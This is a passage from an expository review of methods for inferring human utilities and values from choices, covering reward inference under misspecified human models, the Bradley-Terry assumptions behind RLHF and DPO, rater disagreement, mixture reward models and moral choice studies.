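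This is some of the best evidence from real people that how well a model predicts choices can differ from how well it recovers utilities, but it rests on only six sets of rankings. The reported significance level, $p < 0.001$, is smaller than a Wilcoxon test on six pairs can produce, so the test presumably counted 25 repeated fits of the models as separate evidence. The researchers also gave the cognitive model prior knowledge about plausible parameter values, while the logit with shifting coefficients had only a general penalty against large shifts. Some of the difference in results may come from that knowledge.

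De Peuter and colleagues also ran simulations with known utilities. In two engineering design tasks with 300 runs each, their method could recommend good designs after about ten questions. The simulated designers chose according to the same model that the method used to interpret their choices, so the test shows that ten well-chosen questions are enough when the model is right. It gives little evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

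### A recurrent network that models deliberation

In *Learning preferences in an accumulation-to-threshold model of decision making*, Rahgooy, Venable and Busemeyer (2021) used a recurrent network to extract preferences from a psychological model called decision field theory. In this theory, a student choosing lunch thinks about taste for a moment, then health, then perhaps taste again. At each moment, the options gain or lose support according to how they compare on that attribute. The student picks the first option whose support reaches a threshold.

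The observer wants to know the student's rating of each option on each attribute and the attention weights, the shares of time the student spends on taste and health. Each step of the network represents a moment within a single decision, whereas an LSTM trained on a commuter's history takes one step per choice. The network's weights are the student's ratings, so a researcher can read them directly.

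The researchers simulated 40 choosers and compared two ways of estimating the same psychological model, the network and maximum likelihood. When the attention weights were known, the network matched the choice probabilities far better than maximum likelihood and ordered more of the options correctly, although it still got the order of 22 to 31 percent of pairs wrong. The next table shows the results when both methods had to infer the ratings and the attention weights together. The ranges cover four data sets, and 0 means a perfect match.

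| Average distance from the truth | Recurrent network | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities | 0.010–0.014 | 0.023–0.169 |
| Attention weights | 0.040–0.070 | 0.019–0.029 |

The network was better at reproducing the choices but worse at recovering how much each attribute mattered. Rahgooy and colleagues explain that when there are more unknowns, more combinations of their values produce similar choices. For example, a student who rates the salad as very healthy and cares a little about health may choose like one who rates it as fairly healthy and cares a lot.

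Neither method recovered the attention weights well. A distance of 0.05 is about what you get by mistaking a weight of 0.5 for 0.2 or 0.25. The true weights seem to have come from a range of 0.3 to 0.7. If so, ignoring the choices and assuming equal attention to both attributes would have given an average distance of about 0.01, which is better than either method achieved.

### Learning the errors from data

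Analysts who don't know what mistakes people make could try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) replaces the assumed decision rule with a neural network. The network takes a map and the rewards at different places on it, and outputs the probability of each move. If the network can learn how someone moves given their rewards, researchers can then look for the rewards that best explain the person's moves.

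Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that one cannot recover both the decision rule and the rewards from choices without extra assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps, and added one of two other assumptions. In one version, the researcher knows the rewards on 7,000 maps, learns the decision rule from those and infers the rewards on 1,000 others. In the other, the researcher knows no rewards but assumes that the person is close to rational. The network first learns to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts its decision rule and the rewards together.

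The researchers tested this on 12 simulated people. These included rational, short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident and temptation-prone people, and half of the 12 also made random errors. The researchers scored the inferred rewards by planning the best route for them and measuring how much true reward that route earned, as a percentage of the maximum. They also tested how well each method predicted moves on new maps with the same rewards but different walls. The table gives the results for the rational person without random errors.

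| Method | Moves predicted on new maps | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a nearly perfect planner, calculated exactly | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learn the rule where rewards are known | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learn both, starting from a rational rule | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learn both, starting from random weights | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method with the best predictions recovered almost nothing of value. Its rewards worked well with its own planning rule but were useless to anyone who planned with an ordinary rule. The method with the worst predictions recovered the rewards almost perfectly. Shah and colleagues note that several moves are often equally good, which limits any method's accuracy, but they don't explain why the exact method's accuracy was so low.

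The misleading method still predicted best on new maps with different walls, even though testing under changed conditions is usually a good way to catch a model that has learned the wrong thing. It might have failed on maps with different rewards, but that test requires knowing the rewards.

Shah and colleagues conclude that learning the rule has some benefit, but that the loss from replacing exact planning with a neural network is much larger. That conclusion depends on the result for the rational person in the table. When the simulated person made random errors, the exact method's score fell from 98.1 to 8.7 percent, while the method with some known rewards scored 91.4. Across all 12 people, the exact method averaged 71.9 percent and the two learning methods with a sensible start averaged 89.5 and 86.4. Learning the errors therefore looks better than the paper's summary suggests if the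 researcher has thousands of maps from people who all plan in the same way, though real people may have different biases in different tasks.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

Mistakes can make a person's utilities easier to infer. Chan and colleagues prove this with a choice between two actions, one with a reward of 0 and the other with an unknown positive reward $\theta$. A perfectly rational person always takes the better action, so we can't learn the size of $\theta$ from their choices. A person who follows the logit formula takes it more often the larger $\theta$ is. With a scale of 1, the probability is 0.73 if $\theta$ is 1, 0.88 if it is 2 and 0.95 if it is 3, so we could work out $\theta$ exactly from enough choices. The perfectly consistent commuter's value of time was hard to estimate for the same reason. However, the proof assumes that the scale is known, and we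 can't learn the scale from choices alone.

Systematic errors can also help reveal a person's utilities. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into a lane between two other cars, with four possible values for how much the driver cares about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed. A method that was given how far ahead the drivers planned assigned the true value a typical probability of 50 percent for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 44 percent for those who planned five, and 25 percent for those who planned seven, which is the same as guessing among the four values.

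In 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of error tested could make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, given the right amount of error and enough data. These included optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control.

All of this requires a correct model of the error. Assuming the usual logit noise instead often gave worse estimates than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guesses. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a large one further away. Under the logit model, this choice implies that the large reward can't be worth much more to them. Approximate models of the error often did much better. Knowing that a person is short-sighted, but not how short-sighted, was frequently enough to beat the logit model.

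These simulations give a strong reason not to treat every error as random noise. They are weaker evidence that real mistakes reveal what people want, because the study had no human participants and no one knows a real driver's planning horizon exactly.

### How accurate the human model must be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that a nearly correct model of human behaviour can still lead to badly wrong inferred rewards. For any data set and any margin of error, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that margin, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half of the largest possible.

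Their proof applies to actions that vary continuously, such as setting a thermostat. For example, a person might like a room at 16 degrees but have a strange attraction to settings within a millionth of a degree of 24. They rarely choose a setting in such a narrow range, so a model without this quirk describes their behaviour almost perfectly. But an observer whose only record falls within that range infers that the person likes a warm room. The example works only if the quirk lies exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Such a narrow quirk cannot arise in a choice between discrete options, such as a bus and a train.

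Their second theorem is more encouraging. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred ones, and $D$ the extra log loss from predicting the person's actions with the assumed human model instead of the true one, when both use the true rewards. Then, on average over possible data sets,

$$E\,\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

The constant $c$ measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves as the reward parameters change. If $c$ is large, wrong parameters fit noticeably worse, and a small error in the human model can only cause a small error in the rewards.

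The usefulness of this guarantee depends on $c$. In a two-option logit with one unknown coefficient and an attribute that differs by one unit, $c$ is the smallest value that $P(1-P)$ can take. If the probabilities stay near 0.55, $2/c$ is about 8. If they can reach 0.99, it is about 200, so the guarantee is much weaker for people who choose consistently. The theorem's condition must hold for each situation on its own, so it fails when time and cost have separate coefficients, because choices on one kind of morning can't determine both. A version that averages over varied mornings might still work.

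The guarantee for specific biases can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues derive a limit on $D$ for short-sighted people. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, the limit is 360. For comparison, random guessing between two actions has a log loss of only 0.69.

Their experiments are more reassuring than these limits. In three grid environments and three versions of a spacecraft-landing game, the error in the inferred reward grew steadily with the error in the human model, without jumps. They also recorded 10 people playing the landing game, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward became more accurate as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards an imitation of these players. The only unknown part of the reward was the position of the landing pad, so the experiment doesn't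 show what would happen with several competing values.

These results are compatible with Chan and colleagues' warning, because the logit assumption is not a small error for a seriously biased person. An analyst can't measure $D$, because it compares predictions made with the true rewards, which the analyst doesn't know. A held-out test compares predictions made with the inferred rewards. A wrong human model and wrong rewards can compensate for each other, as they did in Shah and colleagues' best predictor, so the held-out log loss can be low even when $D$ is large.

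*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which errors several standard models of human behavior can tolerate. It argues that analysts will never eliminate both ambiguity and wrong assumptions, except perhaps in very narrow domains. An analyst can also be wrong about the choice set, for example by not knowing that the railway is closed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites an earlier study of this problem by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan.

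### The missing comparison

None of the simulations by Evans, De Peuter, Rahgooy, Shah, Chan, Hong and their colleagues directly compares how well an LSTM and a random utility model recover utilities. Rahgooy and colleagues come closest, but their network and their maximum likelihood method estimate the same psychological model. Martín-Baos and colleagues did compare a logit with a neural network on simulated transport choices, but they used a network without memory and simulated people who had no habits. Both models recovered the trade-off between two attributes almost exactly in one population.

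A direct test would simulate commuters whose values of time, lasting tastes and habits are known, give both models the same histories, and compare the inferred values of time with the true ones. Some of the commuters would need habits or mistakes that follow a pattern the random utility model leaves out. Otherwise, that model would have the advantage of being correct by construction.

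## Learning values for AI systems from people's choices

Developers of language models use a two-option logit to learn what kind of answers people want. A newly trained language model can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably give helpful answers to questions. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones people preferred. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

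### From comparisons to a reward model

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the method from random utility with Gumbel noise. If $r$ is an answer's observed utility, which they call its reward, the logit probability of choosing answer A over answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}.$$

In this field the formula is named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. The reward model is a neural network that takes a request and an answer as input and outputs the reward as a single number. Developers train it by maximum likelihood on the recorded comparisons. If 62 percent of raters prefer A, the network should learn a reward gap of about 0.5.

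As in any logit, only differences count, so the rewards can't show whether raters thought both answers were good or both were terrible.

In the next step, the developers adjust the language model to earn a high average reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are

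$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{k} \pi_0(k)\, e^{r(k)/\beta}}.$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that needs no separate reward model. It solves this equation for the reward gap and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry formula, so the comparisons train the language model directly.

The scale of the rewards cancels out of a value of time, but it strongly affects how much the adjusted model favors one response over another. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 62 to 38, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.5. If the original model gives A and B equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, a common default in DPO, this gap multiplies the odds of A by $e^5$, or 148, and the adjusted model gives A 99.3 percent of the time.

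### What the formula assumes about raters

The network in the usual reward model can be very flexible about which features make a text good, but it has no information about who is rating. The model assumes that all raters share one reward function and differ only by random noise, and that the amount of noise is the same for all raters and requests. If raters understand requests about cooking better than those about tax law, they will choose less consistently on tax law, and the model will learn smaller reward gaps there even if good answers matter just as much.

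The reward of an answer also can't depend on the answer it is compared with, which rules out context effects and preference cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the known violations of the Bradley-Terry model. Cycles can arise even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. A single reward function fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same reward, which predicts an even split for every pair.

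### When raters disagree

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, study what DPO learns when raters have different tastes. They argue that a single model serving everyone should maximize the average reward across people. DPO instead ranks each answer by how often a random rater would prefer it to an alternative drawn from the training data.

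In their example, one group of raters strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The last two rows of the table show how often a model would produce each summary if it started with all the summaries equally likely and $\beta$ were 0.1.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
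| Reward for the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Model trained on the average reward | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| Model trained on pooled comparisons | 32% | 36% | 32% |

Medium summaries win 50.3 percent of comparisons against either alternative, because two of the three groups slightly prefer them in each pairing. The comparison data show how many raters favour an answer but little about how strongly they favour it. The pooled model's main fault in this example is that it hardly distinguishes between the summaries.

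The ranking can also depend on which answers the developers collected. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share of the data from 2 to 4 percent reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more data of the same kind would not correct this.

They found similar reversals with utilities estimated from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The pooled ranking put the third of four answers first, although every political group ranked it second or third. Ranking the answers by average reward put "not at all likely" first. The test did not involve a language model, and the utilities came from a logit-type model of each group's answers. It therefore shows that the problem can occur with realistic opinions, but not how often it affects chatbots.

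A developer who wanted to maximise average reward couldn't learn from anonymous comparisons which option has the higher average. If 60 percent of comparisons favour A, everyone might prefer A by 0.4 units of utility. But the same 60 percent would result if 80 percent of raters preferred A by 1.1 units and 20 percent preferred B by 6 units, in which case B would have the higher average. Even with complete data on each person, averaging their rewards would raise the same problem as comparing Ana's utilities with Ben's.

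Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studies worst-case distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the trained model delivers. For RLHF and DPO, it is at least roughly equal to the scale of the raters' utilities, even with no penalty for departing from the original model. With the penalty, it can grow exponentially with that scale or have no limit, depending on how the developers sample the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game between two models, keeps distortion to about half the scale, and no method can guarantee better. These results apply to the least favourable populations, so they don't measure how much typical users lose.

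### What an even split means

Researchers who want to model disagreement have to find out what kind it is. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that without the raters' identities, infinitely many mixtures of preferences fit the same data. Its method therefore looks for any set of reward functions that reproduces the observed percentages, even if those functions don't correspond to the real groups.

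Raters may split evenly between two answers because each rater chooses inconsistently, because half firmly prefer each answer, or because nobody has a preference and the form doesn't allow a tie. A developer should average out the noise in the first case, offer different answers to different users in the second, and ask what users want in the third. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves which extra data would help distinguish these cases.

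Two different raters disagree half of the time whether raters are firmly divided, inconsistent, or indifferent. Asking the same person twice identifies firm disagreement, because firmly divided raters never contradict their own earlier answers, whereas inconsistent and indifferent raters do so half of the time. Adding a "no preference" button then separates the inconsistent raters from the indifferent ones. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these two additions are enough to measure all three components, even when they are mixed. The proof assumes that people don't remember their first answer and repeat it. If they did, noise would look like firm disagreement. The tests used only simulated data.

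### Mixtures of reward functions

Several recent methods replace the single reward function with something closer to a mixed logit. In Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, a comparison comes from one of $K$ hidden groups, each with its own reward function $r_k$. The probability of choosing A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \frac{e^{r_k(A)}}{e^{r_k(A)} + e^{r_k(B)}},$$

where the weights $w_k$ add up to one and depend on the request. A second stage adjusts the weights using a description of what the user wants, learned from 50 examples for each criterion. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons that each method predicted correctly, for two sets of criteria. HelpSteer2 includes helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR includes humour and scientific rigour.

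| Training data | Test data | One reward function | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3 | 76.0 | 78.3 |
| RPR | RPR | 65.9 | 78.4 | 82.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5 | 78.4 | 81.3 |
| preference-700K, a large general collection | RPR | 80.0 | 79.0 | 81.1 |

The 16-point gain in the second row largely reflects the training data. Shen and colleagues had removed every training pair on which all the criteria agreed, so the single reward function was trained mostly on contradictory examples. When they trained it on the large general collection instead, it scored 80 percent on the same test, and MiCRo's lead fell to 1 point. MiCRo also received the description of the user's criterion, which the single function did not. Comparing a yogurt model that is given the buyer's identity with one that isn't has the same weakness.

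The "groups" in these data are criteria rather than people. For each criterion, the researchers counted the higher-rated answer as the preferred one. The results show that a mixture can separate humour from rigour, but they don't show that it can find groups of people with different values.

*MoPLEx* (2026) uses rankings of several answers instead of pairs. It assumes that a person picks the best answer by the logit formula, then the best of those remaining, and so on, with a different reward function for each hidden group. On data with several criteria and groups of raters, it sorted rankings into groups 43.7 percent more accurately, in relative terms, than methods with one ranking model or a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, and improved ranking accuracy by a relative 15.2 percent. Rankings have an advantage over pairs because each one records several choices by the same person.

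*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) keeps the raters' identities. It fits a few reward functions that all raters share and gives each rater their own weights on them, much like personal taste coefficients on attributes that a network has learned. Each rater's weights add up to one, and the noise is the same for all raters, so the model may represent a careless rater as a person with mixed tastes.

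In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) cite the mixed logit directly. They multiply the reward gap by a random strength whose distribution they estimate during training. This raised the aggregate performance of one language model, Pythia-2.8B, by 11.2 points over ordinary DPO. On a data set designed to capture diverse values, it also improved the average result across groups defined by age, education and similar characteristics.

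In this model the strength is always positive, so raters can differ in how consistently they prefer an answer but not in which answer they prefer. The method also draws a new strength for every comparison, and averaging over the draws replaces the logit curve with another curve of the same general shape. The new curve might fit better even if all raters were identical, so the improvement, though useful, is weak evidence that the method has detected differences between people.

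### Finding what a moral choice model missed

Researchers have also fitted choice models to explicitly moral decisions. The Moral Machine website asked people which of two groups a driverless car should spare if it had to kill the other. It collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) analysed the 15 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

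The first model was a logit in which the value of a group was the sum of its members' utilities, with separate utilities for a girl, a doctor, a dog and so on. With added penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally, it had 22 parameters. The logit was compared with a feedforward neural network with more than 3,000 parameters, which could combine the same information in any way.

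The network did worse than the logit with little data but better with a lot, so the logit was missing something systematic. The logit's largest prediction errors, where a researcher would normally look for what it missed, can come from bad data. In the dilemma with the largest error, 99.4 percent of 649 participants chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats, while between 11 and 26 percent did in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance could hardly produce such a difference, so something was probably wrong with those records, and a rule designed to explain them would have been useless.

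Agrawal and colleagues instead looked for the largest differences between the predictions of the logit and those of the network, which had smoothed out such oddities. Many involved a person crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally in the other lane. In one such case, the logit predicted that 70 percent of respondents would let the car kill the person, because the penalties for swerving and for illegal crossing together outweighed the difference in utility between the person and the animal. The network predicted 27 percent, and the actual figure was 30 percent. They added a rule that favours humans over animals, along with similar rules for age, sex and other contrasts, then refitted the logit and compared it with the network again.

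| Model | Choices predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities of the characters only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With rules for contrasts such as human and animal | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| After three more rounds of changes | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The final logit model predicted as many choices correctly as the network, and a reader can inspect every coefficient. The process added only 1.2 percentage points to the logit model's accuracy, but it produced hypotheses that the researchers tested in new experiments. One hypothesis was that people's preference for saving humans over animals is weaker when the human is a criminal. In the experiment that tested it, participants chose to save a criminal over a dog at rates 11 to 28 percent lower than for other humans.

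The new rules also make a person's value depend on who is in the other lane, because the bonus for a human applies only when the other group consists of animals. The model still uses the logit formula, but its coefficients no longer give each character a fixed utility. A model that predicts people's choices better is also not necessarily a better guide for a car. A developer who used these coefficients would build in the participants' lower regard for criminals, which many of the same people might reject if it were stated as a rule.

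### Who should get the kidney

*Data-Driven Choice Models for Moral Choice Analysis* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 273 articles and found no machine learning model developed for analysing moral choices. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) has since proposed one that is meant to reach its predictions the way people reach their decisions.

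Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, given facts such as the number of dependents and the years of life each patient would gain. In earlier interviews, people had described using shortcuts, such as considering whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. The model therefore learns a separate curve for each fact, and the curve can be a straight line, a step or flat. One fact can also change the curve for another. The model adds up the values from the curves for each patient and, in one version, applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two totals.

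The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people and to five simulated decision-makers that followed known shortcuts. They held out 30 percent of each person's choices in each of 20 different splits. The table shows the average percentage of held-out choices that their model and some of its rivals predicted correctly.

| Model | First study, 15 people | Second study, 40 people | Simulated |
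|---|---|---|---|
| New model, Bradley-Terry version | 90 | 90 | 89 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 89 | 85 |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87 | 84 | 88 |
| Neural network | 89 | 86 | 87 |
| Random forest | 86 | 85 | 87 |
| Decision tree | 83 | 79 | 82 |

With real people, the new model was as accurate as logistic regression in one study and 1 percentage point more accurate in the other. The argument for it therefore depends on its curves. For one participant, these showed that going from no dependents to one mattered much more than going from one to two, which a straight line can't represent. The model predicted 78 percent of this person's choices and logistic regression 76 percent, a difference well within the variation between data splits.

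The learned curves matched the simulated decision-makers' true rules well, but the researchers had no known rules to check against for real people. A step in a person's curve may mean that the person thinks in steps, or it may only fit a small set of answers slightly better than a smooth curve would. One test would be to ask participants whether they recognise their own curves.

The model also gives each patient a score that doesn't depend on the other patient. One of the simulated decision-makers instead compares the two patients and gives a point to whichever would gain more years of life, however small the difference. The model can only approximate this rule.

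### Moral choices that change from day to day

Asking people once doesn't show whether they would answer the same way next week. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) reports two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, that repeated some kidney scenarios in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial scenarios, people changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed more than 400 people over several sessions and repeated six scenarios within and between sessions. People changed their answers about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the scenario.

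Most answers were therefore stable, but the changes limit how accurately any model can predict them. If two answers to the same question differ 18 percent of the time and each is an independent draw, even a perfect model can predict at most 90 percent of answers correctly. A model that scored higher on a single session would be predicting something specific to that session.

Repeating scenarios within a session helps to separate noise from a change of mind. If someone answers the same scenario differently within half an hour, the difference is probably noise. If their answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, they may have changed their view or been in a different mood. An AI system should presumably adapt to a change of view but not to a change of mood, but it can't distinguish them from the record of choices alone.

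### Inferring how much each value matters

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer named values instead of a single reward. In the first step of their method, experts compare pairs of action sequences on one value at a time, such as how sustainable two routes are, and a network learns a reward function for each value. The second step uses the maximum entropy approach to reward inference to infer, from a particular person's actions, the weight they give to each value.

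The researchers tested the method only on simulated people. In a firefighting task, where the values were professional conduct and saving lives whatever the consequences, the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. In a road network based on part of Shanghai, simulated drivers weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

| True weights | Inferred weights | Random pairs of routes ranked correctly |
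|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

In every case, the inferred weights reproduced the driver's chosen routes perfectly, but the method attributed a concern for sustainability to a driver who had none. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also save fuel in this network, so a driver in a hurry behaves much like one who wants to save fuel. Choices without noise also reveal less about how strong a preference is, and the simulated drivers always took the best route, while the firefighters sometimes took a worse action.

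A navigation system could safely use the wrong weights on these roads, but if electric cars broke the link between speed and fuel use, it might recommend slow, economical routes to someone who only wants to arrive early. The test was also easy because the method had the drivers' complete decision rules instead of a sample of trips, and because the drivers did maximise a weighted sum of the three values.

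### Whether a preference is a value

Even a perfectly estimated utility may not be what people mean by a value. One reason to rely on choices anyway is that anyone can observe them, while values are hard to observe and people can easily claim ones they don't hold. Choosing also means giving something up, as when a commuter pays 2 dollars more for the train, whereas saying in a survey that you care about punctuality doesn't. Inferring utilities from choices also respects the person's own ranking. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977) that the ultimate test of what is good for someone can only be their own wants.

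The last two arguments are weaker for AI training than for train tickets. A rater who compares two answers gives up nothing by choosing one, and often isn't the person who will use it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who acknowledged that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers.

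The first objection to learning values from choices is that people make some choices they would not defend. The commuters who discovered better routes during the Tube strike had taken their old ones because they didn't know about the alternatives, and the owner of the smart pantry ate crisps because they were there. Choices also depend on what is available. Someone in a town without trains takes the bus every day, and may be so used to it that they would show little interest in a train even in a survey.

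Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people build their preferences from their values and reasons, and that these preferences leave out much of what the values and reasons contain. Suppose someone keeps a promise when breaking it would benefit them. A logit model would represent this as a high utility for keeping promises, and would predict that a large enough payment would make the person break it. But the person may regard the promise as a reason not to consider the payment at all.

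Some values may also be impossible to rank against each other. A person choosing between a career in music and one in medicine may find neither better, without finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary in medicine should settle the choice, and often it doesn't. A comparison that forces a choice can't record this. The "no preference" button in Saravanan and colleagues' proposal would record the lack of a preference, but it wouldn't distinguish ties from refusals to compare.

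Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on these standards.

Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values to see how common it is to rely on preferences. They found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values, 82 percent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91 percent did not say whose values they meant. Some papers used other language models as raters, so their data contain no human choices.

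These figures probably overstate how much alignment research as a whole relies on preferences, because the sample consists of papers that cite at least one of four well-known works, all closely tied to learning from human feedback. The finding that 53 percent of papers treated values as fixed is also weak evidence, since two readers agreed on whether a paper treated values as fixed or changing only 51 percent of the time. Agreement on whether a paper relied on preferences was much higher, at about 86 percent.

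Smart and colleagues also argue that optimising preferences commits a researcher to believing that values are individual, fixed and reducible to one dimension. This criticism is too strong for utility models in general. A utility function can include concern for other people, a mixed logit lets tastes differ between people, and an analyst can let tastes change over time. The criticism applies much better to the standard reward model, which assumes one fixed function for everybody.

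Defenders of preferences had answers to several of the objections long before this debate. Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show from their true ones, which they would have with full information and careful thought. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell (2019) uses "preferences" for everything a person cares about, including the welfare of others, and treats behaviour as evidence that a machine must interpret with human limitations in mind. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) base judgements of welfare on choices but let the analyst exclude choices made under bad conditions, such as when the person misunderstands the options.

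These replies deal fairly well with ignorance and temptation. Under Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the small bags of crisps that the pantry's owner used to buy could count more than the large bags they eat at home. But someone has to decide which choices count, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that choices alone can't settle that. Harsanyi would leave the decision to the person's own better-informed judgement, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would involve everyone the system affects. The replies deal less well with values that people refuse to trade or can't rank, because there may be no true preference to discover.

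What a reward model learns depends largely on what developers ask the raters. Raters express a preference when asked "Which answer do you prefer?" but judge against a standard when asked "Which answer is more accurate?" The Bradley-Terry formula fits both kinds of reply equally well. In the data that Shen and colleagues used, the more verbose answer counts as the winner on verbosity, whether or not anybody wanted a longer answer. The network therefore learns a measure of length and detail from those comparisons, which is not a utility even though it is called a reward.
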